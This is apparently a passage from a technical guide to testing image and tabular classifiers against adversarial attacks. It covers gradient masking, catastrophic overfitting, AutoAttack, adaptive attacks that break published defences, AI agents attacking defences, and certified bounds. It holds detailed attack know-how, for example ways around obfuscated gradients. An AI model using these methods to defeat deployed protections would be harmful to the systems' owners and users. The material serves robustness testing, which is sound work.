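Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. At an alignment of 0.05, the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the effect of a full step. A tester who ran only FGSM would have seen the network's score double just as it lost all its robustness.

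The same failure occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters, each responding to a small pattern anywhere in the image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. On an unaltered image its output was mostly negative, so most of the ReLU units after it output zero and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient's direction. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the failure.

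Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalises low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

Alignment is a useful diagnostic because it needs only two gradients per input, but Durgule's results showed that a low value does not prove that a model is weak.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes catastrophic overfitting as a form of gradient masking, in which the network learns to defeat FGSM by making its gradient useless. Other weak training attacks can cause it too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training, and reports it in training with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary. Andriushchenko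 and Flammarion also saw it with two-step PGD when larger perturbations were allowed. A tester therefore needs to know which attack a model was trained on, and should test it with a considerably stronger one.

#### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

One-step training has improved a lot since 2020, but some methods remain unstable. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty fast training methods using the same network design and training schedule, with three runs of each. The table gives some of the averages for CIFAR-10. The PGD-trained network used weight averaging, which smooths the weights over the course of training.

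| Training method | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 48.27% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 2,121 s |
| ELLE | 47.19% | 32.46% | 2,943 s |
| Plain FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |

LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, nearly matched PGD training in well under half the time, and slightly beat it on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images. NuAT did as well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.90% for PGD training.

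SSAT's score was 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the PGD-trained network's was less than 4 points lower. A gap as large as SSAT's suggests that even 50 steps of PGD were following poor gradients.

ELLE's averages hide how poorly at least one of its three runs did under AutoAttack. The standard deviation across the runs was 25.27 points, so, given their average, at least one must have scored below 18%. Under PGD, the standard deviation was 8.82 points, and the average was high enough that no run can have scored below 34%. At least one network therefore appeared at least 1.8 times as robust under PGD as under AutoAttack.

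The benchmark may also understate how often training collapses. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the version of the network that did best under 10-step PGD on held-out images. A network that collapsed late in training would be scored on a version saved before the collapse, which may be why plain FGSM training reached 37.28% rather than something near zero. *SORA* includes plain FGSM training, which is known to be prone to collapse, as a baseline for whether other methods avoid the problem. A tester should attack the exact version of the model that people will use, and repeat the test after any retraining.

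### Masking built into a defence

Some defences mask gradients by design, whatever the network learns. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call these masked gradients *obfuscated gradients* and distinguish three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They can come from numerical instability or from an operation that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 becomes 1111110000. The output is constant within each level and jumps between levels, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

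Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence randomly changes the input or the network. A gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.

Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as those in a defence that runs a network repeatedly to clean up the input before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along the chain. A hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred slopes of 2 to about 10³⁰.

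#### The review of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Each paper argued for robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

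The table shows four of the seven. The defences used different datasets and budgets, so only the two figures in each row are comparable.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding or compressing the image | Shattered, and in some versions stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
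| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy from about 50% to 30% at the same perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

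The partly defeated defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator; the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, one of them Mądry and colleagues' method, and the original claims for both held up.

The review covers one conference in 2018, so its proportions do not describe defences in general. It does show that careful researchers can run a white-box attack and still overestimate a defence's robustness by 50 points or more.

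#### How to attack through the masking

To get around shattered gradients, the attacker replaces the operation that causes them with a smooth approximation, but only in the backward pass. If a defence cleans up an image x to give g(x), and g(x) is close to x, the simplest approximation is to ignore the clean-up and use the classifier's gradient at g(x) as the gradient at x. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but useful over many steps, so the attack may need more of them. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in the forward pass as well, the attack became much weaker or useless against the defences where they tried it.

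When gradients are stochastic, the attacker averages them over several random draws at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging ten independent draws reduces the random part of the gradient by a factor of about 3.2 and leaves the shared part unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step against a defence that randomly switches off units, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation had used only one gradient step.

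Testing a randomised model also requires a rule for what counts as an error. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that uses random resizing, they counted a success only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten, and the attack still succeeded on every image.

When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can search over a different set of variables. If a defence moves every input onto a restricted set of images, the attacker can search within that set. The defence would leave those images unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through its long computation. Approximating the backward pass can also work, and Athalye and colleagues did this against PixelDefend.

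### Five checks for masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masked gradients. Each contradicts something that must hold for a sufficiently good attack, so a tester can check for each one. The checks are most informative once the step size, number of steps and loss are well chosen, because a badly configured attack can produce the same behaviours.

1. Compare FGSM with PGD on the same model, inputs and budget. PGD should cause at least as many errors, since it can reach every point that FGSM can. If FGSM causes more, PGD is probably stuck at a low peak in the loss.

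2. Compare the white-box attack with a transfer attack or one that uses only the model's outputs. A white-box attacker can do anything that a less informed attacker can, so the white-box attack should be at least as strong. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its own paper, where accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% under examples transferred from another network.

3. Raise the budget until the attacker can turn any image into any other, which takes an ℓ∞ budget of 1 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy should then fall to 0%, unless the model gives the same answer to everything. If some inputs survive, the attack is failing on them.

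4. Try random changes on inputs that survived PGD. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more per input. A search guided by gradients should not miss adversarial examples that are common enough to find by chance. The check takes a lot of computation, since 100 inputs need ten million forward passes, and finding nothing is weak evidence because random changes seldom hit rare failures.

5. Run the attack at several increasing budgets. Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so the true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget. It should fall clearly when the budget grows a lot. A flat curve well above 0%, or one that rises, means that the attack is missing adversarial examples. This check needs PGD, because FGSM can step past a region of errors as the budget grows.

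A warning sign shows that the measured accuracy is too high, or at least that the attack is unreliable, but it does not identify the cause. The tester should look for non-differentiable operations, randomness and very long computations, then apply the remedy for the cause they find.

The first check will not detect catastrophic overfitting, because PGD does far more damage than FGSM to a collapsed network, which is the expected order. The large gap is a warning about the FGSM result, but the PGD result may be sound.

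### When the checks miss masking

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not rely on gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

Popovic and colleagues studied parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs of misleading gradients. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They then ran FGSM and 10-step PGD, first using one gradient per step and then using the average of 25 gradients per step.

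| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, averaged gradients | PGD | PGD, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | – | 50.94% | – |
| One noise level per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| One noise level per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 62.86% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add at least about 10 points of robustness. With averaged gradients, both noisy networks did worse than the one without noise.

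The five signs may not have revealed this because they compare attacks with one another. Moderate noise weakens every gradient-based attack without making it useless. PGD still beats FGSM, larger budgets still cause more errors, and random changes still cause few, so the results come out in the expected order even though the measured accuracies are too high.

Under FGSM with averaged gradients, the network with one noise level per weight still scored 62.86%, slightly above the 61.72% of the network without noise. Only PGD with averaged gradients showed that the noisy network was weaker. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding such an attack to the checks for randomised defences, but caution that it may still miss some gradient masking.

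If a model behaves randomly at test time, the tester should average the gradients over repeated random draws, even if all five checks find no problem. The number of draws is sufficient when doubling it no longer lowers robust accuracy.

### When FGSM beats PGD for another reason

The first check applies only to white-box attacks. In a transfer attack, PGD raises the loss of a substitute model, and the target's loss may not rise with it.

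Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest used for malware detection. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and has no useful gradient, so they trained a small neural network to imitate it, attacked the network, and tested the resulting inputs on the forest. FGSM had a higher success rate than PGD at all eight budgets. It peaked at 52.9% at a budget of 0.15, where PGD reached 43.7%. PGD peaked at 45.2% at a budget of 0.20.

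These figures don't show whether masking occurs in the forest. Alevcan and colleagues suggest that PGD fits its changes too closely to the substitute network. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that part of FGSM's advantage comes from making larger changes. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, while PGD's changes were on average about 21% shorter in ℓ2 length. Comparing the attacks at equal length would help to separate the two effects.

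The absolute rates also need care because they count all errors after the attack, and the forest already misclassified 11.8% of unaltered files. The attacks changed the numerical features without producing working programs, so a real attacker might be unable to make the same changes.

The attacks on the substitute network, however, were white-box, so the checks apply to them. Alevcan and colleagues give a transferability score, which is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the substitute. Their figures imply that the success rate on the substitute was about 66% for both attacks at every budget from 0.01 to 0.20. A white-box success rate that stays the same while the budget grows twentyfold is the fifth warning sign. But the paper also describes this rate as rising with the budget, so the problem may be in the reported scores rather than the attacks. Either way, the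 explanation based on overfitting to the substitute needs better evidence.

The paper recommends FGSM for large-scale transfer tests. That may be reasonable for similar pairs of models, but it does not justify replacing PGD in a white-box test. The paper also recommends adversarial training on FGSM examples, which can cause catastrophic overfitting in a neural network.

### How FGSM can rank models wrongly

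Misleading gradients can affect comparisons even between networks that nobody has tried to defend. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) trained networks with and without batch normalisation on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then tested them with FGSM at a budget of 4/255 and with 20-step PGD at 1/255.

| Network | Batch normalisation | Clean | FGSM at 4/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
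|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | No | 90.06% | 32.51% | 70.47% |
| VGG11 | Yes | 92.48% | 40.86% | 63.87% |
| VGG16 | No | 91.89% | 23.26% | 63.18% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 93.70% | 51.28% | 56.05% |
| ResNet50 | No | 92.15% | 28.23% | 49.33% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 95.60% | 38.07% | 36.37% |

For all three designs, the network with batch normalisation appeared more robust than the one without it under FGSM, but less robust under PGD. The largest reversal was for VGG16, where batch normalisation raised accuracy under FGSM from 23.26% to 51.28% but lowered it by about 7 points under PGD.

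Benz and colleagues attribute the reversal to the shape of the loss. Much as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did, they measured how similar the gradient at an image is to the gradient at a slightly changed version of it. Batch normalisation lowered this similarity, so a single large step became less reliable, while an attack that recomputes the gradient could still succeed. When adversarial training used only attacked images, batch normalisation had no visible effect on the similarity or on robust accuracy.

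The different budgets weaken the comparison. The ranking of two models can change as the budget grows, so in principle both rankings could be right. Running PGD at 4/255 would show whether they are. PGD under an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 also ranked the networks without batch normalisation as more robust in all three cases, which makes it more likely that the FGSM ranking was wrong.

On the ResNet50 with batch normalisation, FGSM found fewer errors than PGD despite having four times the budget. FGSM at 4/255 left 38.07% accuracy, while PGD at 1/255 left 36.37%. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so the true robust accuracy at 4/255 can be no higher than 36.37%, and FGSM overestimated it.

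## Checking the result with stronger attacks

If PGD already shows that a model is too weak for its purpose, the tester can stop, because a stronger attack can only lower the score. A high PGD score needs more evidence to support it, especially if training may have flattened the loss surface that PGD climbs.

### When a PGD score is enough

In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), Naseer, Khan and colleagues show how much accuracy under the same PGD test can depend on training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. A network trained on one-step examples from large random starts had 0% accuracy under PGD. They then added label smoothing, which sets the training target for the true class below 100% and divides the rest among the other classes. With a target of 25%, accuracy rose to about 75%. That is higher than the best score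 on the public leaderboard in 2026, which belongs to a far larger network.

Naseer and colleagues argue that label smoothing flattens the loss close to the training data, which leaves PGD little slope to follow even though harmful changes remain further out. The effect shrank considerably when they trained on ten-step adversarial examples, as in Mądry and colleagues' method.

A PGD score is therefore a reasonable estimate if the network has ordinary PGD training, no unusual components and no signs of misleading gradients, and if an error of a few points does not matter. The tester should also run AutoAttack when ranking two models that are a few points apart or supporting a claim about a new defence.

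### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the tester has no settings to choose. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, call it the standard benchmark for robustness. It runs four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss. It takes 100 steps from one starting point.
2. Targeted Auto-PGD with the logits-ratio loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. It takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered input. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes.
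3. Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), with 100 steps for each of the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries to the model and uses no gradients.

The targeted attacks try classes that an untargeted attack might never approach. With the logits-ratio loss, targeted Auto-PGD found more errors than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack with five random restarts and 35.93% under the targeted attack.

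FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It approximates the boundary between the true class y and a target class t as flat. The estimated distance to the boundary is then:

(z_y − z_t) / ‖gradient of z_y − gradient of z_t‖

The denominator uses the dual norm, as in the logistic regression example, where the same calculation gave a distance of 0.55/3.6, or about 0.153. A deep network's boundary is curved, so FAB moves towards the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within the budget. Because FAB uses the gradients of the logits, it avoids the underflow that can stop an attack that uses cross-entropy loss.

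Square Attack is a random search. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it picks a square at a random place in the image, shifts the colour values inside it to the edge of their allowed range, and keeps the change if the model's scores move closer to an error. It is usually weaker than the gradient-based attacks, but it still works when the gradients are useless.

AutoAttack counts an input as an error if any of its four attacks succeeds. Combining attacks matters even when their scores are similar, because they may succeed on different inputs. On one CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, accuracy was 29.73% under targeted Auto-PGD and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% under all four attacks combined. Of the 10,000 test images, there were 217 on which FAB, the best single attack, failed but another attack succeeded.

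### The 2020 retest of published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. The table shows five of the results.

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Targeted Auto-PGD | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
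|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
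| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

PGD had given a nearly correct estimate of the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of 47.04% by 3 points, and each of its three gradient-based attacks came within a point of the combined result.

On Pang and colleagues' model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, only 4 points below clean accuracy, while the other two gradient-based attacks left 0%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 35.82%. When a gradient-free attack outperforms a gradient-based one, as it did here with the cross-entropy attack, that is a warning sign of misleading gradients.

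Zhang and Wang's model used label smoothing. Naseer and colleagues write that defences of this kind generally pass the usual checks for misleading gradients. But Square Attack reduced this model's accuracy to 59.12%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 64.42%, which is the same warning sign.

No single attack was reliable on every model. On Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable. It never left model accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best single attack did, while the gap reached 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

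#### Why Square Attack did best on MNIST

Square Attack gave the lowest accuracy of any single attack on eight of the nine MNIST models, and tied with targeted Auto-PGD at 0% on the ninth. On those eight, accuracy was 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points lower under Square Attack than under the best gradient-based attack. The other attacks must therefore have missed some adversarial examples because they followed these models' gradients.

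Croce and Hein do not identify the cause, but it may be thresholding. MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, so a network can ignore many small changes by applying a threshold. Suppose a unit outputs zero until a pixel reaches 0.3. At a pixel value of 0.1, the slope is zero, so the gradient does not show that raising the pixel could have an effect. Yet an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise it to 0.4 and switch the unit on. Square Attack can find this change because it makes the full change and checks the network's output. PGD can find it only if a random start or an earlier step happens to take the pixel past the threshold.

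A tester with data of this kind, such as scanned text or line drawings, should include an attack that doesn't use gradients, even if the PGD result looks normal.

### What the tests cost

The table shows the computation needed for one input that survives every attack. Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, and each PGD run needs one more forward pass to check its last point.

| Test | Gradients | Forward and backward passes |
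|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 3 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 41 |
| PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | 500 | 1,010 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 4,020 |
| AutoAttack | 1,900 | about 9,700 |
| PGD, 200 steps, 180 restarts | 36,000 | 72,180 |

AutoAttack computes 1,900 gradients, of which 100 are for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 900 for targeted Auto-PGD and 900 for FAB. Square Attack adds 5,000 forward passes, and FAB needs some extra forward passes to check its points. In total, AutoAttack takes about 240 times as many passes as 20-step PGD, but about as many gradients as PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

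The last row shows the PGD test used for the one published result that AutoAttack did not lower. Accuracy was 52.81% under that test and 52.84% under AutoAttack, which used about a nineteenth as many gradients.

The average number of gradients is lower because AutoAttack stops attacking an input once it has found an adversarial example. A weak model therefore takes much less time to test than a robust one. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack runs the first attack on 87.14% of images, the second on at most 44.75% and the third on at most 44.28%, for an average of at most about 890 gradients per test image.

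#### Shorter versions

A tester can save computation by leaving out test images or attacks. Using fewer images makes the measured robust accuracy less certain. Croce and Hein tested their ImageNet models, which had about 28% robust accuracy, on 1,000 images. At that accuracy, a random sample of 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

In the 2020 retest, adding the other three attacks to targeted Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.24 points on the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. But it lowered accuracy by 4.26 points on one of Wang and Zhang's models, by 5.57 on an MNIST model and by 13.84 on Xiao and colleagues' model. A shorter test is reasonable for tracking an ordinary adversarially trained network during development. For a final result, or for any unusual defence, the tester should run all four attacks on the full test set.

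#### Models that behave randomly

If a model's answers vary from run to run, the standard version of AutoAttack can overestimate its robustness. For such models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step and used untargeted losses. They left out FAB in three of the nine tests because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make the model classify the input correctly again. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

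Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used a randomised version of AutoAttack on a network whose internal units start in random states. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without adversarial training. This is higher than any figure on the RobustBench leaderboard, but they caution that the results are not directly comparable because the protocols differ. They also ran Square Attack, transfer attacks from a ResNet-50, and PGD with 10 to 100 steps. These are sensible checks, but to support a claim that the network beats the leaderboard, it would have to be tested with an attack that someone else designed for it.

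### Attacks designed for one defence

To design an adaptive attack, a tester studies a particular defence, looks for whatever stops the standard attacks, and changes the attack to get around it. The tester might replace an operation in the backward pass, average over random draws, or attack a related model first.

No fixed set of attacks can reliably test every future defence. Croce and Hein settled AutoAttack's methods in 2020, so anyone designing a defence now can keep adjusting it until AutoAttack fails to break it. Even an honest researcher who tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score may be selecting for errors in the test. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues make a similar case for using adaptive attacks to test language models.

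#### What adaptive attacks changed on RobustBench

*VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models give up, counts 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, from papers published between 2018 and 2024. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network ranks 79th, with 44.04% robust accuracy.

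RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. The table shows three defences for which these two scores differ, along with the score of the network each defence was added to.

| Defence | Original network | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, lowest known | What found the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with an approximate backward pass |
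| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with an approximate backward pass |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack, plus Auto-PGD examples from the original network |

MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. The output is constant within that range, so the slope is zero and some useful gradients disappear. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.57 points to the leading network, which would have put it in first place. Under the adaptive attack, the defended network scored 0.61 points below the original. In all three rows, the defended network scored higher than the original under AutoAttack but slightly lower under the adaptive attack.

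The leaderboard also has a column that flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. It flags the result for the stable neural ODE but not those for the two MeanSparse models, so a tester should not treat a missing flag as evidence that a score is right.

More computation can also show that a test overestimated robustness. Xiao and colleagues' defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, so a small change to the input can alter which values are kept and make the output jump. The defence had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered that to 7.40%.

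#### Designing the attack

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, shows how a designer can check a defence before publishing it. Wang's defence classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class, and it computes those examples partly from the predictions of the network's original classifier. A small change to the image can switch the predicted class, causing a sudden jump inside the model that the gradient does not reflect. Wang concluded that standard gradient-based attacks would give a false sense of security. Wang therefore ran AutoAttack on several substitute models with usable gradients, including the original classifier, and looked for the worst case among the resulting adversarial images.

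This is a much better test than AutoAttack on the defended model alone. But Wang designed both the defence and the attack, and someone who wants the defence to fail may try harder. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Attack papers typically break many defences at a time, such as ten in 2017 and thirteen in 2020, because researchers seldom consider breaking one defence a publishable result. A defence may therefore remain unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it.

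#### AI agents as testers

AI agents could make independent adaptive attacks much more common. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents carry out such attacks. An agent receives a paper about a defence for image classifiers and the code that implements it, and has to produce adversarial examples that defeat the defence.

To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched almost all the papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises.

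In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest group of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%) but different shares of the real defences (13% and 30%).

These scores date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could build on a library of existing attacks designed new white-box attacks on language models, and the new attacks beat more than thirty earlier methods. A tester can therefore reasonably ask an agent to attack a new defence after running AutoAttack. If the agent finds no adversarial examples, that is only weak evidence of robustness. A successful attack on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence fails, because some of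 the benchmark's implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

### Certified lower bounds

A certificate proves that an input has no adversarial example within the budget, so it provides the lower bound that an attack cannot.

One simple method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each feature can take within the budget. It then calculates the range of possible outputs for every unit, layer by layer. The input is certified if the true class's lowest possible logit is above the highest possible logit of every other class.

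The ranges can be too wide because the method ignores how units depend on one another. Suppose two units both output the same feature x, which can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, and the true class leads by 0.1 plus the first unit minus the second. The units always cancel, so the lead is always 0.1. But the method allows the first unit to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6, which gives a lead of −0.1. The method therefore cannot certify this input, although no change can cause an error.

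Running a certificate and an attack on the same model, test set and budget gives a lower and an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Each input is then certified, broken or undecided. Croce and Hein report an MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues with a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3, and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. Only 64 of the 10,000 test images are undecided, so no future attack within that budget can lower the accuracy by more than another 0.64 points.

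On CIFAR-10, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be just as narrow, but with a large loss of clean accuracy. RobustBench lists a model with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Mądry and colleagues' network reaches 44.04% under AutoAttack, so it is probably more robust, but it has no useful certificate, so that figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. It would be the less robust of the two if the attacks had missed adversarial examples for more than about 12% of the test images.

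Comparing the results of the two methods can also reveal bugs in the code for either one. If an attack succeeds on a certified input, either the certificate is wrong or the attack made a change that isn't allowed, for example one slightly over the perturbation budget. Testers should compare the results input by input, since the overall percentages can look consistent even when the results for some inputs contradict each other.

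## Adapting the attacks to tables, text and multimodal models

FGSM and PGD assume that every feature can move a little in either direction, that one perturbation budget suits all features, and that the perturbed input is still a possible one. Pixels nearly meet these conditions, but table columns and words often do not, so a tester has to change the attack or draw a weaker conclusion from its result.

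### One budget for columns of different scale

Suppose a lender's model accepts an application when this score is above zero:

0.04 × age in years + 0.00002 × income in dollars − 2.85

A 40-year-old who earns $50,000 scores 1.6 + 1.0 − 2.85 = −0.25, and the model correctly rejects the application. Both weights are positive, so FGSM adds ε to both columns. The table shows the effect of ε = 0.05 on unscaled data and on data scaled in two common ways. Min-max scaling maps a column's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Ages here run from 20 to 70 with a standard deviation of 12, and incomes run from $0 to $200,000 with a standard deviation of $40,000.

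| Scaling | Change in age | Change in income | Rise in score from age | Rise in score from income | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 years | $0.05 | 0.002 | 0.000001 | −0.248 |
| Min-max | 2.5 years | $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Standardisation | 0.6 years | $2,000 | 0.024 | 0.04 | −0.186 |

The model makes the same predictions in all three rows because its weights can be converted to match the scaling, but the attack succeeds only with min-max scaling. On unscaled data, nearly all of the effect comes from age. After scaling, income contributes more.

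Scaling in effect gives each column its own budget, equal to ε times the column's range or standard deviation. Converting the budget back to years and dollars lets a reader judge whether the change is small, and also shows how outliers affect it. A single income of $2 million would stretch the min-max range tenfold, and ε = 0.05 would then allow a change of $100,000. Tests of one feature at a time need the same conversion.

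### Changes that a table does not allow

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, distinguish four kinds of constraint. Some columns cannot change, some have upper or lower limits, some take only whole numbers or categories, and some must agree with other columns (for example, a total must equal the sum of its parts). Constraints can change whether an attack succeeds. If the applicant in the example cannot change their age, the min-max attack raises the score only to −0.05 and fails.

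Models often receive categorical features in one-hot form, with a 1 in the column for the category that applies and 0 in the others. If the categories are employed, self-employed and retired, an employed person is (1, 0, 0). PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 might turn this into (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which is not a valid category. A real switch changes two columns by 1 each, so it needs a budget of at least 1, but that budget would let every min-max-scaled number cross its whole range. It is therefore better to apply ε only to numeric features and separately limit how many categorical features may change.

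#### Repairing the result afterwards

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) shows how much validity can matter. Silva, Maia and colleagues tested a classifier of network traffic on 1,000 records with two numerical and two categorical features. The classifier was an ensemble of decision trees, which gives no gradients, so they used attacks that need only its outputs. One of these, HopSkipJumpAttack, changed 81.8% of the model's answers. But some one-hot columns, which should hold 0 or 1, reached as high as 247,739. When Silva and colleagues rounded whole-number columns and kept only the largest entry in each one-hot group, the rate fell to 42.9%.

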